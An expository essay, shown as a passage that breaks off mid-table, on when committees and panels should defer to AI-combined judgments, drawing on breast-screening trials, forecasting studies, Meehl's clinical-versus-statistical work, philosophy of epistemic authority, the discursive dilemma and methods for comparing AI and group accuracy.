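# When groups should defer to an AI aggregate over their own judgment

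## What it means for a group to defer to an AI aggregate

Medical panels, forecasting teams and public bodies have to turn several opinions into one decision, and they do it by voting, averaging or talking until no one objects. Increasingly they also use an AI, either to add its own opinion or to combine the members' opinions. An *aggregate* is a single judgment formed from several people's judgments, with or without an AI's own. The *aggregator* is the rule or AI model that combines them. *Deference* means adopting the aggregate as the group's decision even when the members would have decided otherwise.

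In the British breast screening programme, two trained readers examine every mammogram, and a further human review, called arbitration, settles disputed cases. During 2023 the health service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, ran a commercial AI system called Mia alongside this process. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 10,889 women. The readers could not see the AI's output while they worked. In 1,345 cases, the AI flagged a woman for recall whom the routine process had cleared.

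Recalling all of those women would have added one in eight of everyone screened to the 4.5% whom the readers had already recalled, while ignoring the flags would have missed cancers. Instead, the clinic had human arbiters review the flagged cases with the AI's marks in front of them. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, in addition to the 106 whose cancers routine screening had found. When de Vries and colleagues published, they did not yet know whether the arbiters were right about the other 1,290, because the three-year follow-up for cancers that surface between screenings was not yet available.

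### What the AI does in the group

In Grampian the AI worked as one more reader, one voice among several. An AI can also combine other people's judgments, or draft or facilitate what the group says together.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) included AI models as contributors alongside physicians. They combined physicians' answers to 2,133 written cases with those of five language models of the 2023–24 generation (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4). Each doctor and model supplied a ranked list of diagnoses, and a fixed formula scored each diagnosis by its rank and the past accuracy of its source. The models influenced the combined result without changing anyone else's list.

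Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, used a language model in place of a formula to combine forecasts. They gave Qwen, a Chinese model, the recent forecasts of the economists whom the European Central Bank surveys, along with the true values. They told it to weight each expert by past accuracy, correct for experts who lag behind events, incorporate recent trends, and return a single number. A model that extrapolates a trend adds its own forecast to the experts' forecasts, and a bank that receives only the final number cannot tell how much of it came from the model and how much from each expert.

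An AI facilitator guides the discussion but leaves the decision to the group's members. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 three-person groups to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts that the others lacked. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against early consensus, without knowing which candidate was best. Of those groups, 56.5% chose correctly, compared with 32.6% of groups without a facilitator. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may come simply from greater agreement. Better pooling of facts probably also helped, since groups with a shared facilitator brought up an average of 2.3 privately held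 facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one.

A drafter goes further than a facilitator and writes the statement that members then amend or sign. *Steering* is a systematic push by the aggregator towards some outcomes, whether or not anyone intended it. A drafter has more opportunity to steer than a reader whose vote everybody can see, because the drafter chooses what stays in the summary.

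Real systems mix these jobs. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked with a custom GPT. The clinician and the AI first diagnosed each case separately. The AI then wrote a synthesis of the two opinions and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. It therefore served as voice, combiner and drafter. A clinician who trusted its diagnoses would still have had reason to check its account of the disagreement.

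### How far the group lets the aggregate go

Engineers have long graded how much decision-making they hand over to machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, and *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) distinguishes twenty types of decision authority. For a group, four degrees are usually enough: advice, a default that can be overruled, a tie-breaking or weighted vote, and full delegation. The Grampian figures show how much depends on which degree the group chooses.

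With *AI as advisor*, people see the AI's recommendation and then decide. The Grampian arbiters had roughly this arrangement, since the AI's flag only led to a second look at a woman's case.

When the aggregate is the default, it stands unless somebody overrides it. An *override* is a human decision that replaces the aggregate in a particular case. Suppose the clinic had recalled all 1,345 women except those whom an arbiter actively cleared. The same people would have looked at the same images, but a woman whose arbiter was hurried or undecided would have been recalled, whereas under the actual procedure she was not. The arbiters spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of these cases, so the choice of default matters.

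A tie-breaking or weighted vote counts the AI's output alongside the members' judgments. De Vries and colleagues simulated one such rule, in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both found no reason for recall. At one setting, the rule cut human readings by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine screening had found. In the more general *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. At least one person therefore agrees with every decision, although that person and the AI may have outvoted the other person.

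A group that fully delegates adopts the aggregate's output as its decision, and nobody reviews individual cases. At the threshold the clinic used, the AI alone would have recalled 14.6% of the women.

When an AI only advises a group, the group decides in each case how much weight to give its advice. Under a stronger arrangement (a default, a voting rule or delegation), the group makes most of that decision beforehand, and to make it sensibly it needs evidence about all the cases the arrangement will cover.

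### Why combining judgments works, and what spoils it

The benefit of pooling opinions is usually called the wisdom of crowds. Its oldest mathematical form comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 worked out what happens when people vote on a question that has a right answer. If three members are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority is right about 78% of the time. With eleven such members, the figure rises to 92%. But when members do worse than a coin toss, majority voting lowers accuracy, so three who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35% of the time. Pooling has a similar benefit for numerical estimates, where one member's overestimate offsets another's underestimate.

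So members have to beat chance, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) adds that their errors must not be highly correlated. *Error correlation* is the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same cases. If the three members above were always wrong on the same cases, their majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as each member alone.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than as spread among the estimates. Spread is a poor guide because forecasters can disagree and still err in the same direction. If three forecasters give 60%, 75% and 90% to an event that never happens, their estimates differ widely, but all three are too high. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one who duplicates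 what the group already has.

The main reason to add an AI to a human panel is that it may miss different things than people with similar training, who tend to miss similar things. Zöller and colleagues found evidence of this in the models they tested. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. This benefit is easily lost if members see each other's answers, or the AI's, before forming their own, because an early mistake can then spread through the whole group. The hybrid confirmation tree therefore has the first person and the AI answer separately.

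*Complementarity*, which some papers call synergy, means that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. The measure of accuracy depends on the task. Diagnosticians mostly count correct answers. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

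Complementarity is a demanding standard because the combination has to beat the AI alone as well as the unaided humans. Berger and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which human–AI combinations often did worse than the better of the two alone. The clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* fit that pattern. They averaged 82% to 85% with the AI, depending on who gave the first opinion, and 75% with their usual tools. The AI alone scored 90%, though the gap between it and the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and models ranked new ventures by their prospects, and merging the best human's ranking with Gemini 2.5 Pro's gave a worse result than the model's ranking alone.

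Zöller and colleagues did find complementarity, and the difference is probably not due to chance. Berger and colleagues show mathematically that the hybrid confirmation tree is most likely to outperform both the human and the AI when their accuracy is close and their errors do not overlap much. If that holds more widely, studies of 2024 models may overstate the benefit of mixed panels today. As an AI becomes more accurate than the people working with it, they will make the combined judgment worse than the AI's own unless they contribute something it lacks.

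People who see an AI's output before deciding can make two kinds of error. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's wrong output when one's own judgment or the evidence pointed the other way. *Under-reliance* is rejecting machine output that was right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, people in these data lost far more correct answers through under-reliance than by switching to its wrong answers.

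It can be hard to say which failure has occurred. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replayed past screenings from two London centres with a Google AI in place of the second reader and pairs of human readers as arbiters. The arbiters rejected many false alarms, but they also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, most of whom were diagnosed only later, between screenings or at the next round. These look like cases of under-reliance. But in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the location, the AI had marked the wrong spot. An arbiter who examined that spot and found nothing had a decent reason not to recall her, even though recall was the right answer.

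### From Meehl's formulas to language models

Psychologists were arguing about deference to mechanical judgment long before language models existed. In a 1928 study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 3,000 Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 background factors favoured success on parole. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure.

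The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction clinical if an expert weighed the information in their head, and statistical if a formula did it. Meehl found 16 to 20 usable studies, and in all but one the formula was about as accurate as the expert or more accurate. In his conclusion, reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he called for further research and cautioned that nearly all the studies dealt with one of three outcomes: success in training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis.

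Further research gave the same result. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the clinician. The eight had no obvious feature in common. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more.

One of the studies in Meehl's book resembles a modern trial of AI advice. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction beforehand, their own tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the result was only borderline significant. Some seventy years later, a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without. The model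 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for keeping the power to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so you should ignore its prediction. This exception is valid but easy for experts to abuse, because a broken leg is rare, unmistakable and close to decisive, and most of the reasons people find for departing from a formula are none of those things. If clinicians had been good at spotting such exceptions, their extra information should have put them ahead of the formulas in many of the 136 studies, but they came out ahead in only eight.

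The record of Meehl's formulas does not simply carry over to language models. Grove and Meehl counted a procedure as mechanical only if it gave precisely reproducible predictions, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently on a second try. But a language model can read the case notes, so it can take the broken leg into account if somebody wrote it down, which a parole table never could. That leaves the members to catch whatever nobody entered, such as a symptom the patient mentioned on the way out or a phone call that one committee member took that morning.

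## Which questions a group can hand over

Before a group defers to an aggregate on some kind of question, it needs evidence that the aggregate answers that kind of question better than the members do. That evidence can take weeks or years to arrive, and on questions of value people may not agree on what would count as evidence.

### Can anyone check the answer, and how soon?

| Question | What would settle it | How soon | Facts or values |
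|---|---|---|---|
| Does this woman have breast cancer? | A biopsy if the clinic recalls her, otherwise follow-up | Weeks, or up to three years | Facts |
| Will inflation be above 3% in a year's time? | The published figure | About a year | Facts |
| Would this prisoner reoffend if released? | His later record, if the board releases him | Years, or never | Facts |
| How many people would this policy help? | A trial, or a comparison with places that lack the policy | Years | Facts |
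| Is that worth the cost? | Nothing that all sides would accept | Never | Values |
| Should the agency approve this drug? | Trials settle part of it | Partly, within years | Both |

A factual question can still be hard to check, because the group's own decision may prevent anyone from learning the answer. A parole board learns how the prisoners it releases behave, but never how the others would have behaved. If an AI would have released a man the board kept in prison, nobody can tell which was right. Employers have the same problem with the candidates they turn down.

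By the time a ten-year forecast can be checked, the group will be using another model, so its evidence about the current one has to come from similar questions that can be checked sooner. Deciding whether those questions are similar enough takes judgment.

The checking problem also arises with human experts. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Jennifer Lackey (2018) discusses Sarah McGrath's point that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent, undisputed check on who gets things right. Weather forecasters face such a check every day. McGrath thinks there is no such check on moral experts, and the same applies to an AI that gives moral verdicts.

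A group can still hand over some work on value questions. Lackey cites Alvin Goldman's distinction between the main questions in a field and secondary ones about the existing evidence and arguments. People who disagree about abortion mostly agree on which issues matter, such as the rights of the mother and whether a fetus is a person. A committee could ask an AI to list the considerations on each side, and members could check the list for omissions even though they could not check a verdict.

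### Splitting a mixed question

Most questions that reach a committee mix facts with values. Suppose a council is considering home visits to prevent falls among older residents, at a cost of £600,000 a year. The council could let an AI aggregate answer the factual question of how many residents the visits would help. Whether that is worth the cost depends on what else the money could pay for and how much the council cares about each use.

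If the council decides beforehand that it would pay up to £20,000 for each hospital admission prevented, the visits are worth funding when they prevent at least 30 a year. Members who would have guessed 25 but defer to an aggregate of 40 will fund a programme they would otherwise have refused. They defer on how many admissions the visits prevent, but still decide for themselves how much to pay for each one. Setting that price first matters because a member who dislikes the programme could otherwise respond to the figure of 40 by deciding that preventing an admission is worth only £10,000.

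The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar split for medical devices. Until May 2010, its outside advisory panels voted on whether a device was approvable. Since then, according to *Product Approvability Recommendations from FDA Advisory Committees* (Gulfo, Briggeman and Gamie, 2019), the panels have voted separately on safety, effectiveness, and the balance of benefit and risk. The agency wanted members to vote on the science they knew, not on regulatory issues.

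In August 2023 one of these panels considered Symplicity Spyral, a catheter system that treats high blood pressure by acting on nerves around the kidney arteries. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023) records a vote of 13–0 that the device was safe and 7–6 that it was effective. On whether the benefits outweighed the risks, members tied 6–6 with one abstention, and the chair broke the tie by voting no.

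Part of that disagreement was factual. In one trial, the device lowered blood pressure by 3.9 mm Hg more than a sham procedure did, but in a second trial, where patients stayed on their medication, there was almost no difference. Healio's *FDA approves second renal denervation device to treat hypertension* (2023) quotes the cardiologist Herbert Aronow, who thought that even 2 or 3 mm Hg would probably cut heart attacks substantially. A better forecast of heart attacks prevented would have helped the panel, but members would still have had to decide how much risk a patient should run for a small benefit.

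The panel also had a survey in which patients said they would accept the risks for a chance of lower blood pressure and fewer pills. An AI might help estimate what patients want, which is a factual question, but members still had to decide how much weight to give those wishes. The panel's vote was only advisory, and the FDA approved the device that November.

Even questions that sound factual can contain a value judgment. Under the American statute, as Gulfo and colleagues quote it, a device counts as safe if there is "reasonable assurance" that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. So anyone voting on a device's safety has to weigh benefits against risks and decide how much assurance is enough. A group could separate fact from value more cleanly by asking the aggregate how many patients in a thousand will suffer a damaged artery, and asking its members how many are too many.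 The recall threshold in breast screening also contains a value judgment, since it sets how many healthy women a clinic will call back to find one more cancer. A clinic that accepts the manufacturer's default setting has handed over that choice, perhaps without noticing.

### Should the machine's answer replace the members' own?

If the group has separated out the factual part and knows that a machine answers it more accurately than the members do, they could adopt the machine's answer outright or weigh it against their own views.

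The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the best-known argument for adopting another's judgment outright. His *normal justification thesis* holds that an authority is legitimate to the extent that people better act on the reasons that apply to them by following it than by following their own judgment. Raz developed the idea for political and legal authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he acknowledged that many readers found it implausible, revised parts of the account, and defended the rest.

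Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from action to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* sets out her view that an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons on the matter rather than adding to them, which philosophers call preemption. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not weigh the law against being in a hurry. Her view also implies that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite.

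Raz's case for replacement rests on track records. Suppose, for example, that the machine gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the group gets 75. They disagree on 25, with the machine right on 20 of those and the group on five. If the group always adopts the machine's answer, it scores 90. If it gives the machine extra weight but still keeps its own answer in ten of the disagreements, chosen no better than at random, it can expect to be right in two of the ten and wrong in eight, so its score falls to 84.

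Zagzebski also describes an experiment on rats and people. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62% of the time.

Lackey rejects replacement and treats an expert's testimony as one more piece of evidence, though possibly a very strong one. She points out that the track-record argument does not require anyone to discard their own reasons, because someone who weighs both and always finds the expert's word stronger will score just as well. She also thinks some policies do better than always deferring, such as deferring except when one knows the expert is wrong. For example, if the group overrode the machine in three disagreements and was right in all three, it would score 93.

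Those three are hard to find. On yes-or-no questions, overriding the aggregate improves accuracy only if the members are right more than half the time when they do it, and in this example they are right in only a fifth of all disagreements. Feeling sure is not enough to justify an override, since Meehl's clinicians presumably felt sure quite often and seldom beat the formula.

Lackey's objection from outrageous advice is harder to answer. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and she replies that such advice can defeat your belief that the doctor is an authority. But you need background knowledge to recognize the advice as outrageous, and Lackey asks how you can use that knowledge if deferring to the authority means setting it aside. An AI aggregate might similarly recommend a dose with the decimal point in the wrong place, and members who had truly put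 their own reasons aside would have no way to notice the error.

Replacement also loses information when the two sides agree. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) uses this kind of case to argue against Zagzebski. In the example above, the machine and the group agree on 75 questions and are right on 70 of them, or 93%. When they disagree, the machine is right only 80% of the time. So even a group that always adopts the machine's answer should form its own view first, because it can be more confident in that answer when the two agree.

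Two more of Lackey's objections apply to groups that use AI models. First, preemption offers no way to choose between authorities that contradict each other, and a group can easily have two models that disagree. Second, people who relied wholly on an authority they later reject have little evidence of their own. A panel that stopped recording its members' judgments would be in that position if its supplier withdrew the model.

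Some papers take a middle position. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a limited form of preemption that allows disagreement in a narrow range of cases. When a machine is more accurate than a group, Raz and Zagzebski would have the group adopt the machine's answers across a whole class of questions without reopening each case. Lackey would have the group give those answers great weight but still consider its own evidence. In practice, the group would usually accept the machine's answer under either view, and the disagreement is over how many exceptions to allow.

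Lackey thinks experts owe people explanations, which a bare score cannot provide. She describes an oncologist who has not seen a patient's test results and tells him he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is true and the colleague is reliable, but the oncologist cannot answer any questions about it. Lackey would judge experts partly by how well they explain. This test is risky for a language model because it can explain a wrong answer as clearly as a right one.

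Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that, under Raz's theory, people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. Placani uses this condition to criticise the theory, but it is good advice for a group choosing a machine. If nobody can establish that the machine is accurate, its accuracy gives the members no reason to defer to it. And since there is no agreed way to check verdicts about value, Raz's argument gives a group no grounds for handing those over, however well the machine does on facts.

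### Does being right give anyone the right to decide?

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2009) calls the inference from knowing best to being in charge the *expert/boss fallacy*. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor's expertise gives patients reason to believe the doctor, but the right to operate comes mainly from their consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

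Estlund looks for that basis in justifications that every reasonable point of view could accept. He excludes some views, such as the belief that one race may rule another, but does not require the rest to be true. Expertise fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. If knowing the truth were enough, the followers of the true religion, whichever it is, should rule over everyone who sincerely doubts it. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he gives the economist Bryan Caplan the same reply on giving economists more votes, since some citizens could reasonably doubt that economists would decide better. Citizens could just as reasonably doubt a language model whose maker keeps its training secret.

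Accuracy still matters. A coin toss gives everyone an equal chance, but nobody would accept laws made that way. Estlund models democratic authority on the jury trial. A jailer must not free a convict because he thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds him partly because trials tend to reach the right answer, though they don't have to be the most accurate method available. Estlund accepts that some procedures may be more accurate than democracy but denies that they would have its authority.

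People who judge procedures by their results find this too generous to bad decision-makers. *Estlund on Epistocracy* lays out the argument they want to save: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Estlund denies the last step. Jason Brennan, a political philosopher quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, tries to do without that step. He replies that competence need not give anyone a right to rule, as long as incompetence removes that right.

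Brennan's reply is strong for a medical panel. If the panel dismisses a far more accurate aggregate and misdiagnoses a patient, the patient has a legitimate complaint, even though nobody put the aggregate in charge. The reply is weaker for a legislature, because someone has to define competence, and citizens will dispute the definition as much as they dispute the policies. *Authority and Expertise* adds that even citizens with good reason to follow experts may have reason to follow different ones, so no expert gains authority over them all. The same would be true if they trusted different AI models. But reasonable people have doubted democracy too, and it is not obvious that democracy passes Estlund's own test.

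Deferring to an aggregate is simpler for private groups because the people affected can consent. Members of a forecasting team can agree to be bound by an aggregate, and a patient can agree to be diagnosed by one. A public body makes decisions for people who have not consented. It can still accept an aggregate's estimate of how many people a policy would help, much as a court relies on a laboratory's findings, but it has to decide for itself whether to adopt the policy. Whether the law would hold the body's members responsible is a separate question.

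### When the majorities contradict each other

Once a group has split its question into parts, somebody has to combine the answers. Suppose a three-member panel may approve a drug only if it is both effective and safe.

| | Effective? | Safe? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority votes are inconsistent even though each member's votes are consistent. Two of the three members find the drug effective, two find it safe, and two vote against approving it. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern, which philosophers call the *discursive dilemma*, in courts. Most judges may find that a valid contract existed, and most may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only one judge finds both and holds him liable.

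List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no voting rule meeting three conditions can always give a group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes everything those judgments imply. The rule must accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all members alike, and settle every proposition in the same way, based only on what members think about that proposition.

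A group therefore has to give something up. It can talk until opinions align, which may never happen, or let the chair decide, which ends equality between members. It can require a very large majority on every point, but with three linked propositions the threshold has to be more than two thirds, so the drug panel would need unanimity and would decide nothing. The remaining option is to give votes on some propositions priority over votes on others. The panel can follow the majorities on the premises (effective, safe) and approve the drug, or follow the majority on the conclusion and reject it.

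Neither choice is always more accurate. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, Christian List considers members who are each right about each premise 65% of the time. When both premises are true, such a member recognises this only 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. For an eleven-member panel with independent judgments, those figures give the following chances of approval.

| The drug is in fact | Following the premises | Following the conclusion |
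|---|---|---|
| Effective and safe | 72% | 30% |
| Effective but unsafe | 13% | 2% |

A group that follows the premises approves far more of the good drugs but also more of the dangerous ones. Whether it is worse to reject a good drug or approve a dangerous one is a question of value, so the group cannot leave the choice of rule to its software supplier.

In other cases the members are better at judging the conclusion. List imagines the board of a space agency, whose experts can often tell that something is wrong with a shuttle but not which component is faulty. If they vote on each component separately, every component may pass, and the board will declare a faulty shuttle safe. The board should instead follow its members' vote on whether the shuttle as a whole is safe.

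Such conflicts need not be rare. List finds that if every possible combination of judgments on two premises is equally likely, the share of cases in which the two methods disagree approaches a quarter as the group grows. The share may be higher or lower in real panels. The premise rule can also give members a reason to misreport their judgments. Member B, who wants the drug rejected, can get that result by falsely calling it ineffective. B would gain nothing by lying in a vote on the conclusion alone.

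A language model that combines the members' written opinions has to resolve the conflict. Given the three opinions on the drug, it could report that the panel finds the drug effective and safe and therefore supports approval, or that most members oppose approval. Either summary would be faithful to part of what they wrote, and a group that sees only one may not realise the other was possible. An AI that drafts a group's statement can create the same problem by adding reasons. List describes legislators who unanimously want to protect a habitat, although a majority rejects each reason for doing so.

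The group should therefore tell the aggregator before the vote which majority to follow, because afterwards everyone can see which rule favours their side. Pettit observes in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of reasoned debate is compatible with voting on either the premises or the conclusion, so a general commitment to that ideal will not settle the choice. List and Pettit add that nothing marks out certain propositions as the premises, so the members must also agree on those.

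A group can leave out a premise that matters to its decision. In 1998 an FDA panel considered the antibiotic Synercid for infections with a bacterium resistant to vancomycin, another antibiotic. Gulfo and colleagues report that members voted 7–3 that the drug had not been shown to be safe and effective for this use, and then 9–1 to recommend approving it. An aggregator that based its decision only on the vote about safety and effectiveness would have rejected the drug. Patients with resistant infections have few other options, which may be why the members wanted the drug available despite evidence they found insufficient. If so, they should also have voted on whether patients had alternative treatments.

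## Testing the aggregate against the group's own judgment

To find out whether an AI would answer a factual question better than its own members, a group needs to compare their judgments with the AI's on past cases whose answers are now known. The choice of cases, and of what counts as the group's own answer, can reverse the result.

### Setting up the comparison

The test cases should be ones that nobody used to build, adjust or choose the AI. If a group tries ten prompts on the same 200 cases and keeps the one that scores best, part of that score is luck, and the prompt will probably do worse on the next 200. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) therefore recommends withholding some cases from that selection and having assessors mark the answers without knowing which system gave them. A language model's training data may also include the outcomes, which is a particular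 risk when the test cases are past forecasts.

A second AI is a poor substitute for known outcomes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a study in which a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI judge, but by 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. The same prompt reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

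Members should record their answers before they see the AI's, because afterwards nobody can tell what they would have decided alone. To also learn how members do with the AI's advice, the group can show them the advice in a randomly chosen half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael 2024) explains how such an experiment can compare people alone, people with AI and the AI alone. In that paper's data, replacing a human judge with a risk score or a language model made the classifications worse.

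The AI should be compared with the verdict that the group's normal procedure reaches, since a typical member may be much less accurate. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, ran a commercial AI on 249,402 Danish screenings. They set its threshold to match the first reader's specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared. The AI then found 62.6% of the cancers, close to the first reader's 63.5%. But the full Danish procedure, with two readers and an arbitrator, found 74.0% at almost the same specificity. Replacing the whole procedure with the AI would have meant missing about 230 more of the 2,033 cancers. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* also found that an AI deciding alone did worse than double reading with consensus conferences.

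The Danish comparison probably favours the human readers somewhat. Doctors looked for cancer straight away in the women the readers recalled, but a cancer that only the AI had flagged counted only if it surfaced within two years. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed 115,973 British women for 39 months, long enough to include cancers found at the next screening. A Google AI flagged 54% of the cancers found in that time, compared with 44% for the first reader, and it also found more than the readers' consensus did. When the researchers counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the AI flagged 91%. A group should decide what counts as a right answer, and how long it will wait for one, before it sees any scores.

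Accuracy weights all errors equally. Suppose that over 1,000 cases a panel raises 200 false alarms and misses 20 diseases, while an AI raises 90 false alarms and misses 60. The AI makes 150 errors to the panel's 220. But if one miss does as much harm as five false alarms, the panel's errors do as much harm as 300 false alarms and the AI's as much as 390. The two do equal harm when a miss is 2.75 times as bad as a false alarm, so members need only agree on whether the ratio is higher or lower than that.

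If the AI gives a score, the group can move the threshold to trade false alarms for missed cases, or the reverse. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI systems that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. In a Philippine programme, raising the threshold for a laboratory test from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of tests avoided from 25% to 42%, and the share of cases missed from 4% to 10%. These figures are rough because the programme seldom tested people the AI had cleared.

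The harm from errors also matters when a study calls an AI "non-inferior", meaning no worse than the humans by more than a chosen margin. Kelly and colleagues set the margin for specificity at five points. In their sample, a drop that large would have meant recalling about 5,700 more healthy women. The actual drop was about one point, but a group could not tell that from the word "non-inferior" alone.

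An AI that does better overall than a group's own judgment can still do badly for some of the people it judges. Chen and colleagues cite a South African study of a tuberculosis system. Among people who did not currently have the disease, the system correctly cleared 87% of those who had never had it but only 37% of those who had had it before. Old scarring can look like active disease on an X-ray. A clinic might defer to such a system for patients who have never had tuberculosis and keep its own procedure for those who have, if that procedure does better for them.

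Results from small subgroups are seldom conclusive. In the London screening replay by Warren and colleagues, 25 of the 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 cancers, so the study could have missed even a substantial difference. Testing many subgroups also produces false positives, since one or two in 29 will cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. It helps to name the important subgroups beforehand.

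### Who is right when they disagree

To find out whether the AI and the group fail on the same cases, the group has to count how often each was right when the other was wrong. Their two accuracy figures don't show this. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 past yes-or-no cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group right | 700 | 80 | 780 |
| Group wrong | 150 | 70 | 220 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

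The group answers 78% of cases correctly and the AI 85%. They disagree in 230 cases, and one of them is right each time, so somebody who settled every dispute correctly would score 93%. In another 70 cases both give the same wrong answer, which stands unless somebody rejects it despite their agreement.

Deferring to the AI gets 150 of the 230 disputes right, or 65%. An arbiter, whether a chair or the second person in a hybrid confirmation tree, must be right in more than 65% of them to do better. An arbiter who is right in 75% would bring overall accuracy to about 87%. Tossing a coin would bring it to 81.5%, which is better than the group alone but worse than the AI. A group can therefore improve its accuracy by adding a human arbiter and still do worse than if it had deferred to the AI.

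The table also gives a rough measure of error correlation. If the errors were unrelated, the group and the AI would both be wrong in about 33 cases (22% of the AI's 150 errors). Here they are both wrong in 70, which lowers the best achievable score from about 97% to 93%.

To check that the AI's lead is real, statisticians use McNemar's test, as Kühl and colleagues did. They ignore the cases that both the AI and the group got right or both got wrong, and compare the number that only the AI got right with the number that only the group got right. If the two were equally good, a split as uneven as 150 to 80 would almost never occur. With only 100 cases in the same proportions, the split would be 15 to 8, and chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about one time in five.

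In the Danish data, the first readers and the AI found nearly the same number of cancers (1,291 and 1,273), but 23% of all the cancers were found by only one of them. The AI did better than the first readers on cancers that surfaced between screenings and worse on those that the screening programme had found.

### When people and AI correct each other's mistakes

A group also needs to know how its members respond to the AI's answer. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) give each case a three-digit code that shows whether the person's first judgment, the AI's judgment and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). They call the eight possible codes *reliance patterns*. Suppose the panel above sees the AI's answers and reconsiders its 230 disputes.

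| Pattern | What the panel did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Kept its right answer | 60 |
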